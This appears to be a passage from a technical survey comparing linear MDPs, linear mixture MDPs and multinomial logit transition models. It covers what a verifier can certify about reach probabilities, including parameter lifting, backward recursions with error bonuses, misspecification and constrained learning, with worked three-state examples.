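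This renormalisation makes planning stable but does not produce a probability distribution. Weights of −1 and 2 become −1/3 and 2/3, which sum to 1/3, and the ridge weights from the same example become −0.2 and 0.8. Grünewälder and colleagues show that for finite state spaces, under conditions on the data and the regression, the effect of renormalisation disappears as the sample size goes to infinity. Their algorithms keep the original weights.

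With finite data, the original confidence bound may no longer hold after renormalisation. The constant function 1 has a true expectation of 1, but the renormalised weights in the example give 1/3. If V lies between 0 and H and the absolute values of the original weights sum to S ≥ 1, renormalisation changes the estimated expectation by at most (S − 1)H. Adding this term to the bound restores the guarantee, but for S = 3 the term alone is 2H. Setting negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest would give a probability distribution, but its confidence bound would need a similar correction.

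### Anchor states

Cui and Yang avoid negative weights by choosing where to collect data. Anchors are state-action pairs whose features can represent the features of every other pair as a weighted average, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the web-page example, an all-sport page and an all-politics page are anchors. A page that is 70% sport then has the estimated distribution

P̂ = 0.7P̂_sport + 0.3P̂_politics,

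where each distribution on the right consists of observed frequencies. An average of valid distributions is valid, so no correction is necessary.

Even when the features are nonnegative and sum to one, the estimated kernel may not be a probability distribution. The features (1,0), (0.5,0.5) and (0,1) all have this form, but the weights of −1 and 2 still arise because the data contain no transitions from the politics page. To avoid this, the analyst has to sample at the anchors, which may be impossible with a fixed record of past transitions.

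One could instead fit the measures to old data while requiring each to be a probability distribution. With features of this form, every fitted kernel is then valid. The true measures satisfy this constraint if a pure example of each feature exists. But if every page is between 40% and 60% sport, the "pure sport" measure may have negative entries even if all actual transition probabilities are nonnegative. The constraint would then exclude the true kernel.

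With anchors, any planning method can use P̂ as if it were the true kernel, which Cui and Yang call the plug-in approach. They prove that for K anchors and a discount factor γ, K/((1 − γ)³ε²) total samples are enough for an ε-optimal policy, up to constants and logarithms. This rate matches the known lower bound and does not depend on the number of states. For K = 20, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it gives two million samples.

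The value functions in the proof depend on the same samples as P̂. The analysis of LSVI-UCB handles this problem with a cover that has d² parameters. Cui and Yang instead replace the estimated distribution at one anchor with the true one and add u times that anchor's weight to the reward at every state-action pair. For a suitable number u, this modified MDP has the same action values as the estimated one. The samples from that anchor therefore affect the values only through u, so an evenly spaced grid over u is enough for a cover.

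The resulting kernel is valid everywhere, but it may not be close to the true one in total variation. Cui and Yang point out that making it close would require a number of samples proportional to K times the number of states. To build a confidence set, one can choose a set of distributions for each anchor and take all their weighted averages. If the linear model is exact and every anchor's set contains its true distribution, the combined set contains the true kernel.

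The method may need many anchors when the features have many extreme points. If feature vectors with three components lie on a circle, none is an average of the others, so every distinct vector needs its own anchor. Misspecification also loosens the bound on the policy's shortfall, which increases by 16√ξ/(1 − γ)² if the true kernel is within ξ of a linear one in total variation. For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.0001, the increase is 16, which exceeds the largest possible policy value, 10.

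### Multinomial logit models

A different way to guarantee valid probabilities is to change the form of the kernel. In a multinomial logit mixture MDP, which Hwang and Oh introduced in 2023,

P(s'|s,a) = exp(φ(s'|s,a)·θ) / Σ exp(φ(s''|s,a)·θ),

where the sum runs over the next states s'' that are reachable from s under a. The features are known and θ is unknown. Every θ gives positive entries that sum to one. On the ring, we can use a single parameter, with feature 1 for staying and 0 for moving on. The probability of staying is then 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), which is 0.95 at θ = 2.94 and cannot exceed 1 for any θ.

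*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logit Function Approximation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fits θ by maximum likelihood and constructs a set that contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ. As in a linear mixture MDP, this gives a confidence set over transition models, but here every model in the set is a valid probability kernel.

Probabilities respond unevenly to θ. On the ring, when the probability of staying is 0.5, it changes at a rate of 0.25 per unit of θ, but when it is 0.95, the rate is only 0.05. Transitions therefore provide much less information about θ when the probability is near 0 or 1. Theorems account for this with a curvature constant κ, which Li and colleagues define as a lower bound on the product of any two reachable next-state probabilities, over all allowed θ. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) describes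 the corresponding constant for problems without states as the error of approximating the logistic model by a linear one.

If some pair has U reachable next states, 1/κ is at least U². It can also grow exponentially with B, the bound on the length of θ. Hwang and Oh's regret bound is of order κ⁻¹dH²√K over K episodes, so with 1,000 reachable states it contains a factor of at least a million. Li and colleagues reduce the bound to

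dH²√K + κ⁻¹d²H²

by measuring the curvature near the estimate instead of assuming its worst possible value. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) credits Cho and colleagues with the same rate. The second term does not grow with K, but it can dominate for a long time. For d = 20, H = 10 and 1,000 reachable states, it is the larger term until about 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

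*Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2026) gives the latest rate, a regret bound of order dH²σ̄√K, and proves a matching lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Here σ̄² is the variance of the optimal value at the next state, divided by H² and averaged over the states the learner visits, assuming it takes the optimal action in each, so σ̄ is at most ½. It is zero for a drone in open air, where every gust leads to a safe landing.

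However, the algorithm that achieves this improvement starts with an exploration phase whose theoretical length is proportional to d⁶/κ⁸, with κ defined as above. For d = 20, B = 1 and only two reachable next states, the formula gives more than 10¹⁹ episodes before logarithmic factors. Boudart and colleagues say that their experiments suggest this phase is unnecessary in practice, but the proof relies on it. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) gives the first guarantee for parameters that drift between episodes.

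Finding the most or least favourable model is also harder than in a linear mixture. The expected next value is not linear in θ, so maximising it over the confidence set is a non-concave problem even at a single state and action. In their experiments, Boudart and colleagues use a method that finds a local maximum, which may be smaller than the global maximum and so is not a guaranteed upper bound.

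Li and colleagues give a closed-form alternative. They approximate the change in the expected value to second order around the estimate and bound the remainder. Whenever the confidence set contains the true θ, the resulting error bound holds for all functions V between 0 and H at once, so it also limits the total variation distance at each state and action. The margin is wider than an exact search over the set would give.

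Whether the set contains the true kernel depends on a new modelling assumption. A linear mixture does not generally have the logit form with the same features, so an analyst cannot switch forms and keep the old guarantee. The reachable next states must also be known, because the model gives all others probability zero. Since the features have length at most 1, one reachable next state can be at most e^{2B} times as likely as another from the same state and action. For B = 3 this bound is about 400, which rules out a southward gust with probability 0.001 when the only alternative is a northward gust. A larger B would allow it but reduce κ.

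## What a verifier can check with each form

A verifier can bound the probability of an unsafe event using either a linear mixture MDP's set of transition kernels or a linear MDP's error bounds on expected values. The two methods can give very different bounds for the same system, even when its probabilities are estimated equally well.

### Three states and one unknown weight

Let the states be 0, 1 and an absorbing unsafe state U, with a single action. Base model A keeps the process in state 0 and moves it from 1 to U. Base model B moves it from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. The true kernel is (1 − p)A + pB, and the data put p between 0.4 and 0.6. The process reaches U from 0 within two steps only by moving to 1 and then to U, which has probability p(1 − p). This is between 0.24 and 0.25, so a verifier that uses the same p in both states certifies an upper bound of 0.25. If p may differ between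 states, the worst case is p = 0.6 in state 0 and p = 0.4 in state 1, which raises the bound to 0.36.

Now suppose the analyst does not know the base models and treats the system as a linear MDP with one-hot features. The estimate of p is 0.5 in each state, and the error bound on any expected next value is 0.1. With one step left, the upper bound on the probability of reaching U is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 from state 1 and 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 from state 0. With two steps left, the bound from state 0 is

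0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.45.

Subtracting the error bound at each step instead gives a lower bound of 0.10.

Nearly all of the gap between 0.25 and 0.45 comes from knowing the base models. The recursion adds 0.1 at every step, even when no probability distribution could raise the expectation by that much. Replacing 0.1 with the largest increase an allowed distribution can achieve, as in the exact bonus of Neu and Pike-Burke, lowers the bound only from 0.45 to 0.44. Knowing which transitions are possible, including that the process cannot jump from 0 to U, lowers it to 0.36. Knowing that p is the same in both states lowers it to 0.25.

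This comparison even favours the linear MDP, because in the mixture, transitions from both states provide information about the same p. Equal amounts of data from each state would reduce the mixture's margin from 0.1 to about 0.07. The gap also grows with the horizon. Over six steps, the mixture's worst case is about 0.69, while the linear MDP's bound has reached 1.

Many learning results for mixtures allow each step to have its own weight. The two-step probability is then p_1(1 − p_2), which has a maximum of 0.36, so the bound of 0.25 requires p to be the same at every step as well as in every state.

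### Mixtures as parametric models

*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020), by Junges, Katoen and colleagues, studies MDPs whose transition probabilities are polynomials in a finite set of parameters. Any linear mixture MDP with finitely many states is a parametric MDP whose parameters are the mixture weights and whose polynomials have degree one. Fixing a policy that depends only on the current state turns it into a parametric Markov chain, which has no actions left to choose. Junges and colleagues motivate shared parameters with the example of a coin whose bias should not depend on the memory state of whoever is tossing it. An interval model would allow the bias to vary with that state.

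A verifier can check many properties on the same parameter set. In the example, the expected time to reach U from state 0 is 1/p + 2/(1 − p) steps, which is between 5.83 and 6.67 for p between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of visiting state 1 and returning to 0 within two steps is p², which is between 0.16 and 0.36. If the interval contains the true p, these ranges and the bound on reaching U are all correct, so checking more properties does not increase the failure probability δ. A range can still be wide if the regression left some directions of θ unlearned.

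Properties without a time limit need more care, because the probability of eventually reaching a state can jump when a transition probability becomes exactly zero. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the probability of reaching the target is p for every p below 1 but 0 at p = 1. In the three-state example, the interval for p excludes 0 and 1, so the process eventually reaches U with probability one for every allowed p. If the interval included p = 0, the process could stay in state 0 forever.

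The same approach works in continuous time, where a system stays in each state for a random time before moving. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) checks whether such a system reaches a target before a deadline for every parameter value in a region, by converting the problem into a game without parameters. The method gave conclusive answers on all benchmarks, most of them within a second. For the more complex models, the conversion took longer than the check.

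### The hardness of exact checking

Sharing parameters between states makes the bounds tighter but makes exact checking hard. Junges and colleagues prove that deciding whether some parameter values make the probability of reaching a target at least ½ is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. That makes the problem complete for the existential theory of the reals, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) catalogues such problems and lists this one in the same form.

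The proof shows that any polynomial, after shifting and scaling, is the reach probability of some small chain without loops. Take −2x²y + y, which has a negative coefficient and so cannot be a sum of path probabilities as it stands. Adding 2 allows us to rewrite it as

2(1 − x)xy + 2(1 − x)y + 2(1 − y) + y.

Every term is now a positive number times a product of probabilities. Dividing by 8 makes the coefficients sum to less than one, so a chain can choose a term at random and then take one transition for each factor. The chain reaches the target with probability (−2x²y + y + 2)/8, and checking whether this ever falls to ¼ is the same as checking whether the original polynomial ever falls to zero.

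These chains are also linear mixtures in the looser sense, because each transition probability is a known constant plus a known linear combination of the parameters, so the hardness carries over to mixtures with real weights. It applies to deciding whether the probability stays strictly below a threshold for all parameter values. If the probability may equal the threshold, Junges and colleagues prove only NP-hardness for chains. For MDPs in which the bound must hold for every policy, they prove completeness for all comparisons.

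If the number of parameters is fixed, exact checking takes polynomial time for chains and is in NP for MDPs. The worst-case running time grows quickly with the number of parameters, so a problem with ten thousand states and two base models may be easier to check than one with a hundred states and twenty base models.

More complicated properties can be hard to check even without shared parameters. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that checking an interval Markov chain against a property in linear temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events in a run, is PSPACE-hard, and that the best known method may need exponential space.

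### Parameter lifting

Practical tools replace the exact problem with a series of easier ones. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced the standard method, parameter lifting, which lets each state choose its parameter values independently. A verifier computes the worst case of this relaxed model. If that worst case meets the threshold, so does every model whose states share the same parameter values. If not, the verifier splits the parameter region into smaller pieces and checks each one.

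In the three-state example, checking the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6 at once gives the rectangular bound of 0.36. Splitting at 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.30, which is 0.5 × 0.6 in the lower half and 0.6 × 0.5 in the upper half. Ten pieces of width 0.02 give a bound of 0.26. No finite number of splits at round values proves a bound of exactly 0.25, and Heck and colleagues note that splitting may go on forever when the threshold equals the true maximum.

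Heck and colleagues' example has the same structure, with p between 0.3 and 0.6, and adds a second parameter q between 0.6 and 0.7. The largest true probability is 17.5%, but the relaxation gives 29.4%. Proving a bound of 20% takes at least six checks.

A violation in the relaxed model may be spurious, meaning no single parameter vector produces it. To find genuine violations, the verifier can compute the exact reach probability at individual parameter values. In the example, p = 0.5 gives a reach probability of 0.25, which violates any upper bound below 0.25.

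The relaxation is exact when the same parameter value is worst everywhere. The probability p² of visiting state 1 and returning is largest when p = 0.6 at both steps, so the maximum is 0.36 whether the steps share one value of p or use separate values. When the worst value differs between states, the relaxation can be useless. Heck and colleagues describe a process that reaches its target with probability 1 for every parameter value, but the relaxed model can circle between two states forever, so it only bounds that probability between 0 and 1. Splitting the parameter region in half recovers the exact answer in this example.

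The generalised version of lifting replaces each parametric probability with the interval of values it takes in the region. For mixtures, this means that regions may contain invalid parameter values, such as weights that do not sum to one, because the interval model includes only valid distributions. It also works well when many weights appear in a single distribution, as in the inventory example, where the next stock level depends on the probability of each possible demand. Standard lifting may need 2ⁿ⁻¹ actions for a distribution over n outcomes. In a test of this kind, standard lifting took 126 seconds for n = 23 and ran out of memory at n = 24, while the generalised version took less than a second for every n up to 32. On ordinary benchmarks, the generalised version took 1.46 times as long as standard lifting on average.

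Heck and colleagues also combine consecutive transitions that use the same parameter before computing intervals. In the three-state example, the combined transition from 0 to U has probability p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.24 to 0.25, so one check gives the exact answer. With this change, the method solved a benchmark with 100 parameters in under two seconds. Without it, the method failed to solve the five-parameter version within an hour. Because combining transitions changes the number of steps, any step limit must first be turned into a counter in the state.

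*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019), a longer work on the same subject, explains how the model checker Storm reduces the computation needed for many checks. Storm builds the relaxed model once and changes only its numbers for each region. It checks each region first in floating-point arithmetic. Before accepting or rejecting a region, it confirms the result with exact fractions, so rounding errors do not affect the answer.

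### From an ellipsoid to a region

Parameter lifting works on boxes, but a regression on a linear mixture gives an ellipsoid. The smallest box around the ellipsoid allows each θ_i to differ from its estimate by up to β times the square root of the i-th diagonal entry of Λ⁻¹. The box is sound to use because it contains the whole ellipsoid, but it can be a poor approximation in high dimensions. With 20 weights, the ellipsoid fills at most about one 40-millionth of the box's volume. A verifier can split the box and discard any piece that lies entirely outside the ellipsoid, but this may take many splits.

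The rectangular set of Li and Tsuchiya uses the ellipsoid directly. It allows a different θ at each state and action, but all next-state probabilities at one state-action pair must come from the same θ. This can be much tighter than a separate interval for each probability. Suppose base model A leads to states w and x with probability ½ each, base model B leads to y and z with probability ½ each, and the mixture gives B weight p, where p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each state then has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. If w and y are unsafe, their total probability is (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 0.5 for every p, but the separate intervals allow a total as high as 0.6.

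If no θ in the ellipsoid gives a valid distribution at some state-action pair, Li and Tsuchiya allow every distribution there, which keeps their learning algorithm running. A verifier should report this case instead of continuing.

### Backward recursion for a linear MDP

The calculation that gave 0.45 works for any linear MDP. Take a policy π and an unsafe set U, and let W_H be 1 on U and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps, let W_k be 1 on U, and outside U let

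W_k(s) = min{1, φ(s,a)·ŵ + b_k(s,a)}, where a = π_k(s).

Here ŵ is the regression estimate for W_{k+1}, and b_k(s,a) bounds its error. W_0(s) is an upper bound on the probability of reaching U from s within H steps, by the same backward induction as for LSVI-UCB. It exceeds the true probability by at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses b_k along the policy's path.

The functions W_k depend on the data, so the verifier needs a cover of them, as LSVI-UCB does. If the analyst fixes U in advance, forcing the functions to equal 1 on U does not make the cover larger, because two functions within ε of each other everywhere stay within ε after both are set to 1 on U.

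The policy is a bigger problem if it comes from the same data. A value function in LSVI-UCB is a maximum over actions, so a small change in the parameters changes it only slightly. A verifier instead evaluates the risk of an action that the policy chose for its reward. A small change in the estimated rewards can switch the policy from a safe action to a dangerous one, and W_k(s) may then jump from near 0 to near 1. A fine grid over the parameters therefore no longer gives a cover.

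One solution is to take the maximum over all actions at each step. The functions then have nearly the same form as those in LSVI-UCB, and the bound holds for every policy, but it may be far too pessimistic for the policy of interest. A verifier that can choose the policy can instead take the minimum, which gives a policy with a certified bound on its risk. The same kind of cover works because a minimum is no more sensitive to small parameter changes than a maximum.

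### Events in a given order

Some properties depend on what happened earlier. Suppose we want the probability that the process visits state 1 and is back in state 0 after two steps. A process that ends in state 0 might never have left it, so the verifier can add a memory state that records whether the process has visited state 1.

Let m be the memory state, and let m' = δ(m,s') be its new value after the process moves to s'. The recursion now computes a function W_k(s,m), and its target at step k is

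f_m(s') = W_{k+1}(s', δ(m,s')).

For each memory state m, this is an ordinary function of the next state. The kernel and the features stay the same, and the verifier needs one regression per memory state at each step. In the three-state example, W_1 is 0.6 at state 1 after a visit to it, and 0.1 at state 0 before any visit. The bound at the start is again 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the mixture.

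For a linear MDP, every f_m must belong to the class that the error bounds cover. The analyst can ensure this by fixing the memory rule before seeing the data and including the resulting functions in the class, which slightly increases the logarithm in the radius. For a linear mixture MDP, the verifier can add the same memory to the parametric model and reuse the existing confidence set, even for a property chosen after learning ends.

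### Properties chosen after learning

With a linear MDP, a verifier can also check some properties chosen late. A list of m candidate sets for U adds log m to the logarithm of the cover's size, just as a list of test functions does. Allowing any subset of n states requires a list of 2ⁿ sets, so log m is about 0.69n. With a million states, the squared radius then contains a term of about 690,000, which makes the bounds useless in most cases.

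This restriction matters less if the analyst can collect fresh data after choosing the policy and the property. Even with fresh data, W_{k+1} depends on the data for later steps. If each step uses a separate batch of trajectories, W_{k+1} is independent of the batch for step k, so no cover is necessary.

For functions between 0 and 1, using a separate batch of data for each regression reduces the radius from order d to order √d. However, with H batches, each regression has only 1/H of the data, which widens its bound by a factor of √H. Ignoring constants and logarithms, separate batches give a tighter bound when H is smaller than d. For d = 20 and H = 10, the bound is √(dH), or about 14, compared with d = 20 for the covering argument.

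The analyst can use all the fresh trajectories at every step, without splitting them, by computing candidate functions B_0, …, B_H from the old data and then leaving them unchanged. Each function must be nonnegative and at least 1 on U. Fresh data give an upper bound on [PB_{k+1}](s,π_k(s)). If this bound exceeds B_k(s) by at most c_k at every safe state, the probability of reaching U from s is at most B_0(s) + Σ c_k. This is the barrier argument with a different function at each step. The drawback is that the analyst has to check an inequality at every safe state.

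An even simpler method for checking one policy, one starting point and one property is to run the policy many times and count how often it reaches U. If it does so in 250 of 1,000 independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.29 on the probability of reaching U, with 95% confidence. This method does not need a linear model, and its error does not depend on the number of states. But it requires running a policy that may be dangerous, and the bound applies only to that starting point. A linear model can combine data from other policies and estimate the risk from states where the policy has never started.

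### When the assumptions are wrong

All these guarantees depend on the assumed form of the kernel. If the kernel and reward are only within ζ of a linear MDP, Jin and colleagues' regret bound for LSVI-UCB gains a term of order ζdHT, or ζdH² per episode. For d = 20, H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, this term adds about 2 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms, out of a maximum total reward of 10, and more data do not reduce it. For reach probabilities, which are at most 1 instead of H, the same calculation gives an average error of about 0.2 per episode.

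Suppose two web pages have the same topic mix, and so identical features, but one leads to a phishing page with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.05. If nearly all the recorded visits are to the first page, the estimate for both is close to 0.01. With enough such data, the error bound is also small, and a verifier will understate the risk of a policy that favours the second page. One-hot features cannot fail in this way, because each state-action pair has its own estimate and the error bound for an unvisited pair stays wide.

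The base models in a mixture can be wrong. If p in the three-state example is really 0.6 in state 0 and 0.4 in state 1, the true probability of reaching U within two steps is 0.36. With equal data from both states, the estimate of the shared p approaches 0.5, and the verifier certifies a bound close to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, it would wrongly return "safe", and collecting more data would make this error more likely.

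If the true kernel is known to be within ζ of some mixture in the set at every state-action pair, adding Hζ to the worst case over the set makes the bound valid again. In this example ζ is 0.1, so the corrected bound is 0.25 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.45, which is above the true value. The radius of the confidence ellipsoid must also grow by ζ√t after t observations, because the modelling error can shift the estimate by up to that amount in the Λ norm when value targets are between 0 and 1.

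Held-out data can reveal some of these errors. With 1,000 new transitions from each of states 0 and 1, the estimates of p would be about 0.6 and 0.4. Their difference is about nine times its standard error, which contradicts a shared p. With 20 transitions from each, it would be only 1.3 times the standard error. A test that pools the two states could miss the error, because the average is 0.5, as the model predicts.

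An analyst can fix a function V and a model P̂, then average V(s') − [P̂V](s,a) over new transitions. For V between 0 and 1 and 10,000 independent transitions, the result is within about 0.014 of the model's average error with 95% confidence. But an error of 1 at 1% of the visited state-action pairs shifts the average by only 0.01, so this test could miss it. The test also cannot check pairs missing from the held-out data, or establish the bound ζ, which has to hold everywhere.

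An event that both base models treat as impossible is easier to interpret. A single direct move from 0 to U would refute both models. But if the true probability of this move is 0.02, a sample of fifty transitions from state 0 would not include it about 36% of the time.

A linear mixture MDP can give a tight bound in a state with no data, but that bound depends entirely on the base models. A linear MDP extrapolates only through its features and gives a wide bound in feature directions that the data do not cover. This wider bound is safer when the features are reliable but the analyst doubts the base models.

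### Learning under a safety constraint

A constrained MDP has a reward to maximise and a second quantity whose expected total must stay above a threshold. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies linear mixture MDPs of this type, where the rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes but the constraint function is known and fixed. The probability of staying safe can be written as the constrained total if the unsafe set U is absorbing and the constraint function is 1 outside U at the last step and 0 otherwise.

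The algorithm keeps a penalty weight that rises when the estimated constraint value falls below the threshold and otherwise tends to fall. After each episode, it shifts the policy towards actions for which the reward value plus the penalty weight times the constraint value is high. It runs separate regressions for the reward and constraint values, giving less weight to observations with high variance.

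Yu and colleagues prove that the regret and the total constraint violation over K episodes are both of order √(d²H³K), up to logarithms. They assume that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin γ, and the rate holds when d is at least of order H^{7/2}/γ². For H = 10 and γ = 1, this requires more than 3,000 base models, ignoring constants and logarithms. With fewer base models, other terms in the bound may be larger than √(d²H³K).

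As in UCRL-VTR, the proof does not need a cover of value functions, so the policy can change after every episode. Yu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier algorithm for linear MDPs with constraints and changing rewards, which keeps the cover small by mixing random exploration into the policy only once every K^{3/4} episodes. That algorithm's regret and constraint violation grow like K^{3/4} instead of √K.

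Some policies can be unsafe even when the total violation is small. The definition sums the shortfalls before setting a negative total to zero, so episodes that exceed the requirement cancel those that fall short. Suppose the required safety probability is 0.9, and the learner alternates between policies with safety probabilities of 1 and 0.8. The total violation over an even number of episodes is zero, but half of the policies are unsafe.

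The algorithm's constraint estimates also tend to overstate how safe a policy is, because they include a positive bonus to encourage exploration. A verifier can use the same regressions but subtract the bonus at each step, which gives a lower bound on the safety probability. It can also intersect the ellipsoids from the reward and constraint regressions, because both estimate the same θ. With a valid radius for each ellipsoid, the verifier can certify individual policies without further data if the bounds are tight enough.

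### Property types and the two forms

Both columns assume that the model has the stated form and that the error bounds or confidence set are valid.

| Property | Linear MDP | Linear mixture MDP with finitely many states |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a set U, fixed in advance, within H steps | Backward recursion with a bonus at each step; a learned policy needs extra care | Exact check for few weights; otherwise a rectangular bound, tightened by splitting |
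| Reaching a set U chosen after learning | Only if the error bounds cover the resulting functions, or with fresh data | Same confidence set; the bound may be wide |
| A sequence of events within H steps | One regression per memory state and step, with all targets covered | Add the memory to the model and keep the same set |
| Reaching U eventually | Usually no useful bound, because the bonuses accumulate | Possible, with care where a transition probability can be zero |
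| Expected total reward over H steps | Yes, for known rewards with covered value functions | Yes, for any known reward |
| Total variation error at one state and action | Needs one-hot features or limits on the measures | Follows from the error in the weights |
| Safety under every policy | Maximum over actions at each step | Maximum over actions and weights; exact checking is hard with many weights |
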